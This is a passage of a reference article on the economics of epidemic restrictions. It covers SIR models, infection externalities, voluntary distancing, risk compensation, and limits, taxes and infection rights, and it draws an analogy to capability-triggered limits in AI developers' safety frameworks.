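# Restricting activity when danger rises: infection externalities and capability-triggered limits on AI

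## Infection models, AI thresholds and the argument that links them

A state-contingent restriction is a limit on activity whose strictness depends on a measured condition. Governments imposed many of them during the Covid-19 pandemic, closing schools, restaurants and workplaces as infections rose and reopening them as infections fell. Several developers of advanced AI now follow a similar rule. When tests show that a model has reached a set level of dangerous ability, the developer adds protections or holds the model back. The pandemic rules limited social and economic contact, while the AI rules limit the training, internal use or release of models.

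For both epidemics and AI, the argument for a restriction starts from an externality, which is an effect of an action on people other than the one who decides to take it. When someone goes to a crowded bar while infected, other people suffer the illnesses that follow. A company that releases a model may not pay for all the damage that others do with it. Economists have studied the epidemic case for about thirty years. Work on the AI case is recent, and papers on one seldom cite papers on the other.

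### The SIR model

Most mathematical work on epidemics builds on the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and tracks the flows between the groups. Ronald Ross and Hilda Hudson laid the foundations during the First World War, and Kermack and McKendrick systematised the theory in 1927, according to a survey by the economist David McAdams (2020), *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*. Write S, I and R for the shares of the population in each group, so that S + I + R = 1. The share I is the prevalence of the infection. Three equations give the change in each share per day:

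dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people whom one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. It depends on how often people meet and how likely a meeting is to pass on the disease. Because the model assumes that people meet at random, only a fraction S of an infected person's meetings are with someone who can still catch the disease. Each infected person therefore causes βS new infections a day, and all infected people together cause βSI, which is the rate at which people move from the susceptible group to the infected group. The recovery rate γ is the share of infected people who recover each day, so the average infection lasts 1/γ days. Recovered people stay immune.

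Suppose that β is 0.25 and γ is 0.1, so that an infection lasts ten days on average. If 1 percent of the population is infected and 99 percent is susceptible, about 0.25 percent of the population catches the disease that day and 0.1 percent recovers, so prevalence rises.

Whether infections rise or fall depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. At the start of an outbreak, when nearly everyone is susceptible, it equals β/γ, which is 2.5 in the example. Epidemiologists call this starting value the basic reproduction number, R₀. Later the reproduction number equals βS/γ, because some contacts are with immune people. Its critical value is one because, by the second equation, infections grow only while βS exceeds γ.

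An epidemic therefore begins to shrink without any change in behaviour once S falls to γ/β. The immune share at that point, 1 − γ/β or equivalently 1 − 1/R₀, is the herd-immunity threshold. When each case infects 2.5 others, it is 1 − 1/2.5, or 60 percent. Infections continue at a declining rate after that because many people are still infectious when the population crosses the threshold. With R₀ at 2.5 and no change in behaviour, the equations imply that about 89 percent of people eventually catch the disease.

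A restriction on contact lowers β while it lasts. It doesn't change the threshold, because β returns to its old value when people resume their old habits. A vaccine instead moves people out of the susceptible group without making them ill.

### Contact as a choice

The standard equations treat β as a constant, as if people went about their business in the same way whether one neighbour in ten thousand was infected or one in ten. Economic epidemiology makes contact a decision. Bognanni, Hanley and colleagues (2026), in *Economics and Epidemics*, give a compact version. From time to time each person has a need that requires going out, and meeting it is worth some amount z, small for a whim and large for a week's wages. A susceptible person who goes out runs an infection risk of βaI, where a is the rate at which infected people are themselves out and about. If catching the disease costs that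 person ψ, the outing is worthwhile only when

z > βaIψ.

The right-hand side rises with prevalence, so fewer errands are worth the risk as infections increase. Susceptible people stay at home more, and the spread slows. If ψ is zero, nobody has any reason to stay in, and the model reduces to the standard SIR equations. *Equilibrium social activity during an epidemic* (McAdams, Song and Zou, 2023) represents the choice with one extra factor, A, the fraction of susceptible people who choose to be active, so new infections become βASI.

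This changes the course of the epidemic considerably. In a simple case from McAdams, a susceptible person can avoid all risk by taking precautions that impose a burden c per day, and acts as if infection would do harm H. Precautions are worthwhile when prevalence exceeds c/(βH). If infection is 400 times as bad as a day of precautions, and β is 0.25 as before, that level is 1 percent. Below it, nobody takes precautions and the disease spreads as in the standard model. At 1 percent, just enough people take precautions to hold prevalence steady, because infections would fall and precautions would stop being worthwhile if more people took them, and infections would rise and everyone would become careful if fewer did. McAdams calls this phase "epidemic limbo". It ends only when enough people have been infected for herd immunity, which takes more than a year and a half in the example.

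So people restrict their own activity when danger rises, before any government acts, but they consider only the harm to themselves. In these models, an infected person has nothing left to fear and so has no selfish reason to stay at home. Nobody considers the harm to whoever catches the disease next (the infection externality).

The field took shape in the 1990s, in response to HIV. The virus spreads mainly through sex, and economists including Tomas Philipson, Richard Posner, Michael Kremer and Pierre-Yves Geoffard argued that its transmission rate depends on people's decisions and so could not be a fixed biological number. In their 1993 study, Philipson and Posner assumed that people do not know whether they are infected and that both partners must consent to an encounter. In 1996, Geoffard and Philipson introduced what McAdams and colleagues call the standard model, in which people know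 their own health and weigh the pleasure of activity against the risk. Two epidemiologists, Fine and Clarkson, had published a game-theoretic analysis of precautions in 1986, but the economists apparently did not notice it. Economists' interest then faded, and much of the best theory of the next two decades appeared in biology journals. Covid-19 brought many economists back, and one new online journal, *Covid Economics*, published twelve issues in May 2020 alone.

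### AI developers and safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their main input is compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, distinguishes three uses of compute: running existing models for paying customers, research to build stronger models, and research to make models less likely to cause harm. These uses compete for the same chips, so compute used for safety research is unavailable for the other two. AI models also do part of the research that produces their successors, so each advance can speed up the next.

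A safety framework is a developer's published plan for handling severe risks as its models grow more capable. Most rest on if-then commitments, which require safeguards Y to be in place if a model reaches capability X. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), X is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Y is tighter security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring. X is called a capability threshold, and the developer sets it in advance and tests for it. Security measures keep outsiders from stealing the model's trained parameters, while deployment measures keep users from misusing the model. Under OpenAI's framework, a "High" rating requires safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" rating requires them during development as well. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*,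 the company gave its first Critical rating, for cybersecurity, in September 2026. The evaluation organisation METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one and comply with it.

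### From a slogan to an argument

Pacing is a broader idea than safety frameworks, which restrict particular models. It means deliberately controlling how fast frontier AI capability advances. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants slower capability gains so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anton Leicht (2026) makes the epidemic comparison in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*. He describes a policy of going faster when security and resilience look adequate and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions, which he writes is in effect "flattening the curve" of AI progress.

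The phrase was a slogan of spring 2020 for lowering and delaying the peak of infections so that hospitals could treat the people who fell ill. Leicht's reasons for pacing also concern limited capacity. Defenders may still be repairing the weaknesses that one AI model exposed when a freely downloadable equivalent is released, and a legislature may need longer to pass a bill than developers need to produce a new generation of models. He uses the phrase in passing, though, and gives no model to support it.

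Nobody else seems to have applied an epidemic model to capability-triggered limits on AI either. Some researchers do apply epidemic methods to AI, but to different problems: *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) studies misbehaviour that spreads between AI agents, *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) studies the contamination of training data by AI-generated text, and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) adapts disease surveillance to incident reports. The nearest formal counterpart to a state-contingent restriction on AI is Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), which contains no epidemic. In their model, a firm learns about a technology's dangers both by scaling it up and by waiting, and its interests differ from society's. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping growth in each period and adjusting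 the cap as information arrives. The guarantee holds for any private information and any interests that the model allows the firm to have.

The analogy can support a policy only if someone states it as an argument. The argument would conclude that a rule that tightens limits on AI activity as measured danger rises, and loosens them as danger falls, does better than leaving the choice to developers. Five premises would support this conclusion. This formulation of the argument is original to this reference.

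1. Actors ignore part of the harm their activity does to others. Without this, self-interested caution would be enough. The epidemic models build it in. On the AI side, *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that deploy AI systems: when some of the loss from a security breach falls on outsiders, the firm's own reckoning understates the cost to society. Developers of frontier models are a different group with different incentives, so the result does not transfer to them automatically.

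2. The danger of a unit of activity depends on a state that someone can measure in time. An outing at 1 percent prevalence is a hundred times as risky as the same outing at 0.01 percent, which is why it makes sense to tie a restriction to prevalence. For AI the corresponding state would be capability, or perhaps the number of harmful incidents. Measuring it is harder than the if-then form suggests. Anthropic (2026), explaining a rewrite of its own framework, reported that some models had clearly approached its thresholds while its tests could not settle whether they had crossed them.

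3. Neither the restricted nor the unrestricted undo the restriction. People who may not meet in restaurants can meet in kitchens, and travellers from a region without restrictions can bring the infection back. A developer that holds back a release might still use the model internally, and a rival under no such limit might take its customers. Anthropic's rewritten framework acknowledges the second problem by separating what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

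4. Authorities can lift the restriction when the state improves. Prevalence falls as people recover. Capability has no equivalent of recovery: Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the level of a technology can rise or stay put but never drop. If the analogy holds here, the improvement has to come from somewhere else, most plausibly from better safeguards at a given level of capability. Otherwise a restriction that begins as temporary has no natural end.

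5. Restricting activity lowers total harm and does more than delay it. Even in an epidemic this depends on what happens during the delay. Bognanni and colleagues find that if no vaccine ever arrives and the virus cannot be eradicated, the best lockdown rule barely improves on leaving people to their own caution, whereas a vaccine within two years makes restrictions worth having. In Gan's model of AI development safety research takes the vaccine's place, and how much protection a month of it buys is, as he puts it, the "central unknown".

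## The cost that one person's contacts impose on others

In an epidemic, people ignore part of the harm they cause others. We can identify that part and roughly estimate its size with a small extension of the SIR model. The calculation mostly supports the first premise of the argument for restrictions, but under some conditions selfish people are too careful.

### Deriving the externality

Let x be the activity of a susceptible person and y the activity of an infected person, on a scale where 1 is normal life and 0 is complete isolation. Transmission takes one person of each kind, so the number of new infections per day, as a share of the population, is

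βxySI.

New infections are proportional to the activity of infected people multiplied by the activity of susceptible people, so halving either group's activity halves new infections, and halving both cuts them to a quarter. Korinek and Bethune (2020), in *COVID-19 Infection Externalities*, start from this relationship and ask how much activity people choose for themselves.

Suppose that people know whether they are infected. Activity gives a susceptible person a benefit u(x) per day, measured in dollars, which rises more and more slowly and levels off at x = 1. The chance of catching the disease that day is βyIx, and x is the only part of it that the person controls. Write V for the cost of an infection to the person who catches it. The best choice is the level of x at which a little more activity adds as much benefit as expected illness:

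u′(x) = VβyI,

where u′ is the marginal benefit, the gain from one more unit of activity. As with the rule for single outings, caution rises with prevalence. An infected person, who has nothing left to fear, chooses full activity, y = 1, where u′(y) = 0.

Economists compare this outcome with the choices of a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who sets everyone's activity so as to maximise total welfare. If W is the cost to society of one more infection, the planner chooses x and y to maximise

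S·u(x) + I·u(y) − WβxySI.

Differentiating with respect to x and then y gives the planner's conditions.

| | Selfish choice | Planner's choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Susceptible person | u′(x) = VβyI | u′(x) = WβyI |
| Infected person | u′(y) = 0 | u′(y) = WβxS |

An infected person ignores the whole term WβxS, which is the cost of each infection, W, times the number of people a fully active infected person infects per day, βxS. A susceptible person considers the risk of infection but counts the cost of an infection as V instead of W.

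Korinek and Bethune attribute the gap between V and W to two costs that an infected person imposes on others each day. The person infects βxyS others, at a cost of W each, and takes up hospital capacity that other patients need. If c(I) is the daily cost of being ill at prevalence I, one more patient raises the other patients' total daily cost by I·c′(I).

The conditions also imply that the contacts of infected people matter far more than those of susceptible people. When 1 percent of the population is infected, 99 percent is susceptible and both groups are equally active, the planner's term for an infected person is 99 times the term for a susceptible one. In Korinek and Bethune's simulations, the planner therefore cuts the activity of infected people almost to zero and lets susceptible people live nearly as usual. When people act selfishly at the same prevalence, the susceptible reduce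 their activity to 65 percent of normal, while the infected carry on as before.

The planner may not want susceptible people to be less active. The planner counts more harm from each infection than they do, but an outing is less risky once infected people stay at home.

### The size of the gap

Korinek and Bethune estimate V and W in dollars for the United States in the spring of 2020. They assume that an infection lasts three weeks, that each case at first infects 2.5 others and that a quarter of the economy depends on physical contact. An infection shortens expected life by an average of 0.136 years across all ages, a loss they value at $50,000 using official US figures for the value of preventing a death. Crowded hospitals raise the cost. They find that when 1 percent of the population is infected, people act as if an infection costs about $80,000, while the cost to society is about $286,000.

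In their model, one day of normal contact at that prevalence carries a risk of infection close to 1 in 1,000. An outing with a 1 in 1,000 risk has an expected cost of $80 to the person who makes it and $286 to society. Someone who values the outing at $150 will go, at a net loss to society of $136. A charge of $206 would keep that person at home, but someone who values the outing at $400 would pay the charge and go. Korinek and Bethune's parameters imply that a normal day out by someone who is already infected causes about 0.12 new infections, at a cost of roughly $34,000, none of which that person bears.

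The $286,000 is the cost of one more infection when the planner is already managing the epidemic, and it includes what the infected person gives up by staying in isolation. The $206,000 difference therefore covers more than other people's illnesses, and it doesn't measure the damage from an extra case in a country where people choose their own precautions. The ratio also depends on how bad the disease is. When Korinek and Bethune count only its economic cost, which lowers the cost of the disease by 88 percent, the social cost rises from three and a half times the private cost to almost six times, because people then take fewer precautions. They were also writing in April 2020, with early estimates of fatality and hospital capacity. The conclusion that the social cost far exceeds the private cost seems safer than any particular figure.

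All this assumes that the planner can tell who is infected. If nobody can, everyone has the same activity x, and new infections become βx²SI. One more unit of activity by everybody adds 2βxSI infections, but a person who takes other people's behaviour as fixed counts only half of that. The planner counts all of it, and also puts a higher cost on each infection. That cost rises to about $576,000 because, in this case, holding down infections means restricting the whole population.

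In the simulations, when a planner can single out the infected, output falls by 0.5 percent at first and is almost back to normal within six weeks. Without that information, the planner cuts everyone's activity to about a quarter of normal, and output falls by 17 percent before recovering to within 5 percent of normal after thirteen weeks. If people are left to decide for themselves, output falls by only 8 percent at first but is still 5 percent below normal after nearly two years.

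### Harm today and harm later

The factor of two comes from crowding, since each person who goes out makes everyone else's outings riskier. Whether this happens depends on how contacts grow with activity. In *Static and dynamic inefficiencies in an optimizing model of epidemics*, Garibaldi, Moen and Pissarides (2023) use a contact function m(x), borrowed from labour economists' models of how workers and vacancies meet, for the number of contacts each person has when everyone makes x outings. An average outing then involves m(x)/x contacts, so a person who goes out once more has m(x)/x more contacts. If everyone goes out once more, contacts per person rise by m′(x).

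The two amounts are equal when the contact function has constant returns to scale, so twice as many outings produce twice as many contacts. Tennis is roughly like this, because a player meets one opponent however many other people play that day. Someone who joins in takes the place of another opponent who was equally likely to be infected, so nobody else's risk changes. A bus has increasing returns, because when everyone rides twice as often, each ride is also twice as crowded. If contacts grow with the square of activity, as in Korinek and Bethune's model, m′(x) is exactly twice m(x)/x. Garibaldi and colleagues note that there is still little evidence on which case is more realistic, and the answer probably differs between diseases.

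Economists call the harm from crowding a static externality, because it concerns who catches the disease now. A dynamic externality arises when today's choices change how many people are infected or susceptible later, which affects the course of the epidemic. In the notation above, the static harm from infecting someone is V, the harm to that person, and the dynamic harm is W − V.

Phelan and Toda (2021), in *Optimal Epidemic Control in Equilibrium with Imperfect Testing and Enforcement*, isolate the static part by imagining a planner who controls behaviour only for an instant and so takes the future of the epidemic as given. They hold the behaviour of diagnosed people fixed and consider people with no diagnosis, some of whom are infected without knowing it. They prove that this planner never wants undiagnosed people to be more active than they choose to be, or less than half as active. The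 gap between the planner's choice and theirs is proportional to the share of the population with an undiagnosed infection, so it disappears if testing finds every case.

The dynamic part has no fixed sign. Garibaldi and colleagues divide it into three effects:

- *Contagion:* a person who catches the disease today can infect others tomorrow.
- *Medical congestion:* more patients mean worse treatment for each of them.
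- *Immunity:* each recovery brings the population closer to herd immunity.

Contagion and congestion raise the social cost of an infection, and immunity lowers it. People who stay at home ignore all three effects. They spare others some infections, but they also remain susceptible for longer, which prolongs the epidemic.

### When selfish people are too careful

If the immunity effect is strong enough, W falls below V and people go out too little. In *A SIR Macro Model*, Rodríguez (2020) finds this at the start of an epidemic. In his model nobody knows who is susceptible, infected or recovered, each case at first infects 1.8 others, and 3 percent of infected people die. The planner lets the disease spread freely until many people have it, and then imposes a lockdown. Selfish people lock themselves down sooner, because each of them hopes to stay healthy while others catch the disease, recover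 and bring the epidemic to an end. Rodríguez writes that the best policy may then be "to force people to get infected early on".

When people decide for themselves, their early caution does not result in fewer deaths in the end. About 1.8 percent of the population dies, compared with 1.5 percent under the planner. At a fatality rate of 3 percent, about 60 percent of people catch the disease in the first case and half in the second, while herd immunity requires only 44 percent. Selfish people's caution delays infections but doesn't keep the epidemic from going well past that threshold.

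If 60 percent of the population must catch a disease before it dies out, one person's caution mainly changes who is in that 60 percent. Nobody wants to be infected, so everyone avoids contact and waits for others to catch the disease, giving up months of ordinary life. Garibaldi and colleagues call this behaviour a "rat race to shield".

Their simulations indicate how dangerous a disease must be for this to happen. They assume that each case at first infects 2.4 others and that no vaccine is coming, so at most 41.7 percent of people can escape infection. When an infection reduces lifetime wellbeing by 0.83 percent, which can be read as a 0.83 percent chance of death, fear already leads people to limit total infections nearly as much as possible. In the long run 40 percent of them escape infection, and the planner can add less than two percentage points. The planner can still shorten the epidemic,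 and does so by allowing more activity for most of the first two years. When the loss from an infection is only about a fifth as large, people take fewer precautions. After a year and a half, 28 percent have escaped infection, compared with 36 percent under the planner, who wants people to stay at home more.

The prospect of a vaccine reverses the result for the more dangerous disease. If a vaccine will arrive after forty weeks on average, an infection that someone avoids now may never happen, and reaching herd immunity sooner loses most of its value. The planner then wants people to be much more cautious than they choose to be. Hospital crowding also strengthens the case for caution. In one of Garibaldi and colleagues' simulations, its effect almost exactly offsets that of the rat race, although they describe this as a coincidence of the numbers they chose.

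Phelan and Toda also find that the expected arrival time of a vaccine determines the planner's policy. When a vaccine is expected within about a year, the planner keeps activity below the selfish level almost throughout the epidemic. When it is a century away, the planner encourages activity before herd immunity and restrains it afterwards, so that the epidemic stops close to the threshold. This second policy makes sense only if the government can keep intervening until the epidemic ends. A planner who can intervene only briefly never wants more activity, so a government that expects the public to stop complying within weeks has no reason to follow Rodríguez's advice.

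Not every model without a vaccine produces the reversal. Vandenbroucke (2021), in *The Mechanics of Individually- and Socially-Optimal Decisions during an Epidemic*, leaves out both vaccines and hospital crowding, and his planner still wants fewer contacts early on and more later. At the peak, 3 percent of the population is infectious under the planner and 24 percent without one. This is probably because everyone in his numerical example is extremely impatient. He discounts the future by 1 percent a day, so an outcome a year away counts for less than 3 percent of the same outcome today, and few people would spend months at home to outlast an epidemic. Without a planner, 99.5 percent of people eventually catch the disease, and the planner lowers this only to 95.2 percent.

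Korinek and Bethune's model has no vaccine either, but its planner can eradicate the disease, whereas every optimal path in Rodríguez's model ends in herd immunity. This difference probably explains most of their disagreement, because immunity gained through infection has little value to a country that can eliminate a virus and keep it out.

The reversal therefore requires a disease that people fear, lasting immunity after recovery, enough hospital capacity, and no realistic hope of a vaccine or eradication. The government must also be unable to isolate infected people and must keep control of policy to the end. Constant returns in the contact function favor the reversal because they remove the static reason for restraint. Rodríguez assumes constant returns, but Garibaldi and colleagues still find a rat race when contacts grow with the square of activity.

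Covid-19 met few of these conditions. Hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy could not cope with the number of patients, and Britain approved a vaccine about 37 weeks after its first lockdown. The usual conclusion, that people took too few precautions, is more likely to be right here, at least for the period before vaccines were available.

### Limits, taxes and tradable rights

A government that wants fewer contacts than people choose can limit activity directly, tax it, or sell a fixed number of permits for it. In theory each can achieve the planner's outcome, and they differ mainly in how much the government has to know.

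Limits work best when they apply to the right people, as Fenichel (2013), in *Economic considerations for social distancing and behavioral based policies during an epidemic*, showed some years before Covid-19. He compared three arrangements for a flu-like disease that kills nobody: people decide for themselves, a planner sets a separate level of contact for susceptible, infected and recovered people, or a planner must set one level for all. Left to themselves, susceptible and infected people make too many contacts and recovered people make too few. Recovered people are useful company, because a customer whom a recovered shop assistant serves is not meeting an infectious one. (This depends on the contact function. Garibaldi and colleagues assume that the recovered make no difference to anyone's risk.)

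A uniform limit on contacts keeps recovered people at home along with everyone else, and it stops susceptible people from adjusting to their own risk. Fenichel shows that even the best uniform limit can leave society worse off than no intervention. He does not show that this usually happens, but a government that cannot distinguish people by health status cannot be sure that even a well-designed closure will help.

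Phelan and Toda reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They distinguish lockdowns, which restrict people without a diagnosis, from quarantine, which restricts people known to be infected. The best lockdown policy recovers less than a tenth of the welfare the epidemic destroys when people act in their own interest. Quarantine recovers much more, even when tests miss most infections. Testing without quarantine makes matters worse in their simulations, because people who learn they are infected stop taking precautions.

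Taxes let people choose their own level of activity but change its price. In the model with known infections, a tax of WβxS per unit of activity on infected people and (W − V)βyI on susceptible people reproduces the planner's outcome. The $206 charge in the example above is a tax of the second kind. To set these taxes, the government needs to know who is infected, how the disease spreads and what an infection costs, but not how much a person values a particular outing. Korinek and Bethune show that a penalty of W − V for catching the disease could replace the tax on susceptible people. They offer this to help explain the externality, not as practical advice. One difficulty is that people who would owe about $200,000 after a positive test would avoid being tested.

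*Efficient policy interventions in an epidemic* (Bisin and Gottardi, 2021) proposes a market in infection rights, modelled on tradable pollution permits. Individuals must buy rights in proportion to the probability that their social activities infect them, and firms must do the same for infections at work. The government sets the number of rights equal to the efficient number of infections, and the market sets the price. People who can easily avoid infection do so and buy fewer rights. The government returns the surplus revenue to the public.

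The right price covers only the costs that the buyer would otherwise ignore. For a firm it is

b + g,

where b is the worker's suffering in money terms and g is the cost of public health care. Lost output does not appear because the firm in this model pays sick workers their full wages and so already bears that loss. An individual ignores the lost output, A, but already counts the suffering that his or her own infection would bring. If each infection that a person risks comes with Δ further infections among others, the price for an individual is

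(g + A)(1 + Δ) + bΔ.

Suppose treatment costs $5,000, lost output $3,000 and suffering $60,000, and Δ is one half. The firm then pays $65,000 per infection and the individual pays $42,000. An outing with a 1 in 1,000 chance of infection would cost the individual $42 in rights.

According to Bisin and Gottardi, the main advantage of such a market is that the government needs less information. To impose efficient limits on a thousand different firms, officials would need to know each one's productivity, how easily infections spread there and what precautions would cost. With a market, they can issue the right number of permits knowing only the distribution of these characteristics across the economy, and all firms face the same price. If every firm and person were alike, the market would hardly reduce the information the government needs.

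For individuals the advantage is smaller. The efficient price for each person depends on the cost of their treatment, how many others they are likely to infect and how much a dollar matters to them. The government could set such prices if these differences followed visible traits such as age. Even then, age would affect the price in opposing ways. Young people cost less to treat, which lowers their price, but their outings pose more risk to others relative to the risk to themselves, which raises it.

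Officials also seldom know where someone caught a disease. Bisin and Gottardi prove that knowing the average infection rate among a firm's workers is enough, provided that the firm and its workers each buy rights for all infections in the workforce and get the excess back as a rebate that does not depend on the number of infections. The proof is correct, but the scheme is hard to picture in use, because at the prices above each worker would owe $42,000 for every infected colleague, minus the rebate.

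A tax equal to the price of a right has the same effect as the market if the government's information is accurate. To set the tax, the government has to estimate the harm per infection instead of the efficient number of infections. The two remedies have different effects if conditions change in ways that only firms and individuals can see. Bisin and Gottardi find that a fixed price does at least as well as a fixed number of rights in getting firms to take precautions. For social activities, a fixed number usually does better when the infectiousness of those activities changes, and a fixed price does better when the harm from an infection changes. Direct limits cannot respond to such changes, and for firms' precautions they never do better than a fixed price. Taxing activities is probably easier than taxing infections, with high rates on concerts and crowded assembly lines and rebates for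 masks and testing. These remedies require a capable tax administration, and Bisin and Gottardi expect governments without one to fall back on general lockdowns.

Bisin and Gottardi's model covers a single period, so its prices leave out the dynamic externality. They suggest adding it to the price, which would then have to change with the state of the epidemic, much as the strictness of a trigger rule does. The added amount could be negative, since under Rodríguez's conditions the government would subsidise going out in the first weeks and tax it later. To set the price, the government would need to forecast whether a vaccine will come in time and whether eradication is possible, and trading in infection rights would not provide that forecast.

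## Voluntary caution and what restrictions on movement added

In a dangerous epidemic, people cut many of their contacts voluntarily, and a restriction on movement can only remove those that remain. People may also respond to a restriction by taking less care in other ways. Both possibilities matter for the third premise of the argument for restrictions, that nobody undoes them, and make it hard to say how much the lockdowns of 2020 achieved.

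### How caution responds to danger

Carnehl, Fukuda and Kos (2022), in *Time-varying Cost of Distancing*, give a simple rule for how much activity people give up of their own accord. Let x again be a susceptible person's activity, with 1 as normal life. Staying in costs little at first and more with each further cut, so they set the daily cost of distancing at k(1 − x)²/2, where k measures how much people dislike it. The expected loss from infection that day is βIxV, where V is still the cost of an infection to the person who catches it. The sum of the two is lowest when

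1 − x = βVI/k.

The left-hand side is the share of normal activity that the person gives up. It doubles when prevalence doubles, until the person stays at home entirely. People in this model consider only today's risk. Schnyder, Molina and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding Nash epidemics* that distancing is also proportional to prevalence when people plan for the whole epidemic, at least if no vaccine arrives before herd immunity.

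Because the rule depends on prevalence, one person's caution reduces everyone else's need for it. If the neighbours stay in, a trip to the shops is safer today and fewer people are infectious next week, so others go out more. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that the more other people do something, the less each person wants to do it.

Models usually treat other people's caution as a substitute for one's own, though some forces work against this. Gans (2022), in *The Economic Consequences of R̂ = 1*, points out that if others are careful now, the future looks safer, which makes it more worthwhile to reach that future uninfected. Going out is also less enjoyable when others stay home. McAdams and colleagues show that with this effect, the same disease can take several different courses. In one of their examples, of a disease from which nobody recovers, about 90 percent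 of people are infected in the steady state. In other equilibria, where activity rises and falls in waves, the long-run figure is only about 20 percent.

With ordinary substitution, behaviour pulls the reproduction number towards one, as in epidemic limbo, where caution holds prevalence steady. Suppose that β = 0.25 and γ = 0.1, as before, and that people give up 20 percent of normal activity for every 0.1 percent of the population that is infected. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the reproduction number is 2.5x, where x is activity as a share of normal. It equals one when activity is 40 percent of normal, which people choose when prevalence is 0.3 percent.

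Gans proposes treating a reproduction number of one as the normal state of an epidemic with no intervention. He notes that estimates for many regions stayed near one after the first outbreaks of Covid-19. He admits that this is an approximation. It is good only while prevalence is low, because each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, which slowly shifts the balance.

When the reproduction number is just below one, infections run in long chains. If each case causes 0.9 others, one extra infection leads to a total of ten, including itself. At 0.95, the total is twenty. This is why *The Hammer and the Dance* (Collard, Hellwig and colleagues, 2020) finds that the infection externality can be very large after the peak, when people grow impatient to resume their old lives and do so too quickly.

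An order to halve outings has no effect on someone who has already cut theirs by 60 percent. It affects people who have cut back less because they are less afraid or gain more from going out. Closing bars and restaurants works differently in Carnehl and colleagues' model, where it lowers k because people who stay home miss out on less.

Suppose that closures lower k by a fifth in the example above. On the first day people give up 75 percent of their activity instead of 60 percent, and the reproduction number drops to about 0.63. Infections fall, people become less afraid, and they go out more until the reproduction number is back at one. Activity is then 40 percent of normal, as it was before the closures, but prevalence is 0.24 percent instead of 0.3 percent. Anyone who compared movement in two such countries, one with closures and one without, would find no difference and might conclude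 that the closures had done nothing, even though they had cut infections by a fifth.

Gans also argues that if the reproduction number tends towards one anyway, a government that aims to bring it just below one is asking for little more than people would do voluntarily.

### When safer contact leads to more infections

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a protective measure has made each act safer. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers partly offset the protection from car safety devices by driving more dangerously. In an epidemic, the question is whether people could take enough extra risk to outweigh the protection.

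Dasaratha (2022), in *Virus Dynamics with Behavioral Responses*, derives an exact condition. In his model activity q brings a benefit of q − aq², so without a disease everyone chooses 1/(2a). People who have not recovered do not know whether they are already infected. If catching the disease costs C, they all choose

q = 1/(2a + D), where D = CβSI/(S + I).

Here β is the chance that a meeting between an infected and a susceptible person passes on the disease. D measures how dangerous activity is, and it is large when the disease is costly and contagious and when many people are infected while many others can still catch it. New infections are βq²SI. Dasaratha proves that a small reduction in β, such as masks might bring, *raises* new infections if and only if

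D > 2a.

At D = 2a, activity is 1/(4a), which is half of normal. The condition therefore holds exactly when people have given up more than half of their normal activity. Suppose they have given up half and masks make each meeting 1 percent less infectious. They respond by going out about 0.5 percent more. Because a meeting takes two people, the number of meetings rises by about 1 percent, which cancels the benefit of the masks. If people have given up more than half, they respond more strongly and infections rise.

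The same condition determines the effect of a partly effective treatment. When D exceeds 2a, making the disease slightly less harmful increases its total harm to health, because the extra infections add more harm than the milder illness prevents.

D is highest when prevalence is high, so the perverse effect is most likely near the peak of a severe epidemic. Early on, when few people are infected and most live normally, masks and ventilation work almost as well as they would if people did not change their behaviour in response. Dasaratha simulates a disease that lasts 14 days and is as bad as losing six months of normal activity. With a basic reproduction number of 2.5, an estimate for the original strain of Covid-19, the condition never holds. With a reproduction number of 7, an estimate for the delta variant, it holds near the peak and for some time afterwards.

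The difference follows from the fact that each case infects just one other at a peak. Infections depend on the square of activity, so if most people are still susceptible, activity at the peak must be about 1/√2.5 of normal, or 63 percent, for the original strain and about 38 percent for delta.

The result for the original strain depends on who is careful. In Carnehl and colleagues' model, infected people carry on as usual, so susceptible people have to make the whole reduction. The halfway mark still determines whether safer contact backfires, but people pass it at the peak of any epidemic whose basic reproduction number is much above two. Both results are theoretical and are not evidence that masks raised infections anywhere.

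Dasaratha proposes combining protective measures with restrictions or campaigns that keep people apart when prevalence is high. A binding limit on contact does not prompt the same response while it lasts, but it may cause problems later. Carnehl and colleagues also consider distancing fatigue, in which each day of staying in makes the next one harder to bear, so that k rises with past distancing and declines with rest. They prove that fatigue alone cannot cause a second wave, because it builds up too slowly, but that suddenly ending a restriction can. In one simulation, a strict lockdown at the start of an epidemic leads to more total infections than no lockdown, because people come out of it tired of distancing while most of them can still catch the disease. They liken this case to China's Covid-19 lockdown.

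### Fatalism

In all these models more danger makes people more careful. The opposite response, fatalism, occurs when people conclude that they will be infected whatever they do, or already are, and stop taking care. It can be perfectly rational. If each of n risky acts has a chance p of causing infection, one more act raises the total chance of infection by

p(1 − p)ⁿ.

The second factor is the probability of having escaped infection so far. For someone with ten earlier acts, one more adds about 0.9 percentage points to the probability of infection if p is 1 percent, and 3.5 points if p is 9 percent. If p is 50 percent, it adds only 0.05 points, because that person is almost certainly infected already.

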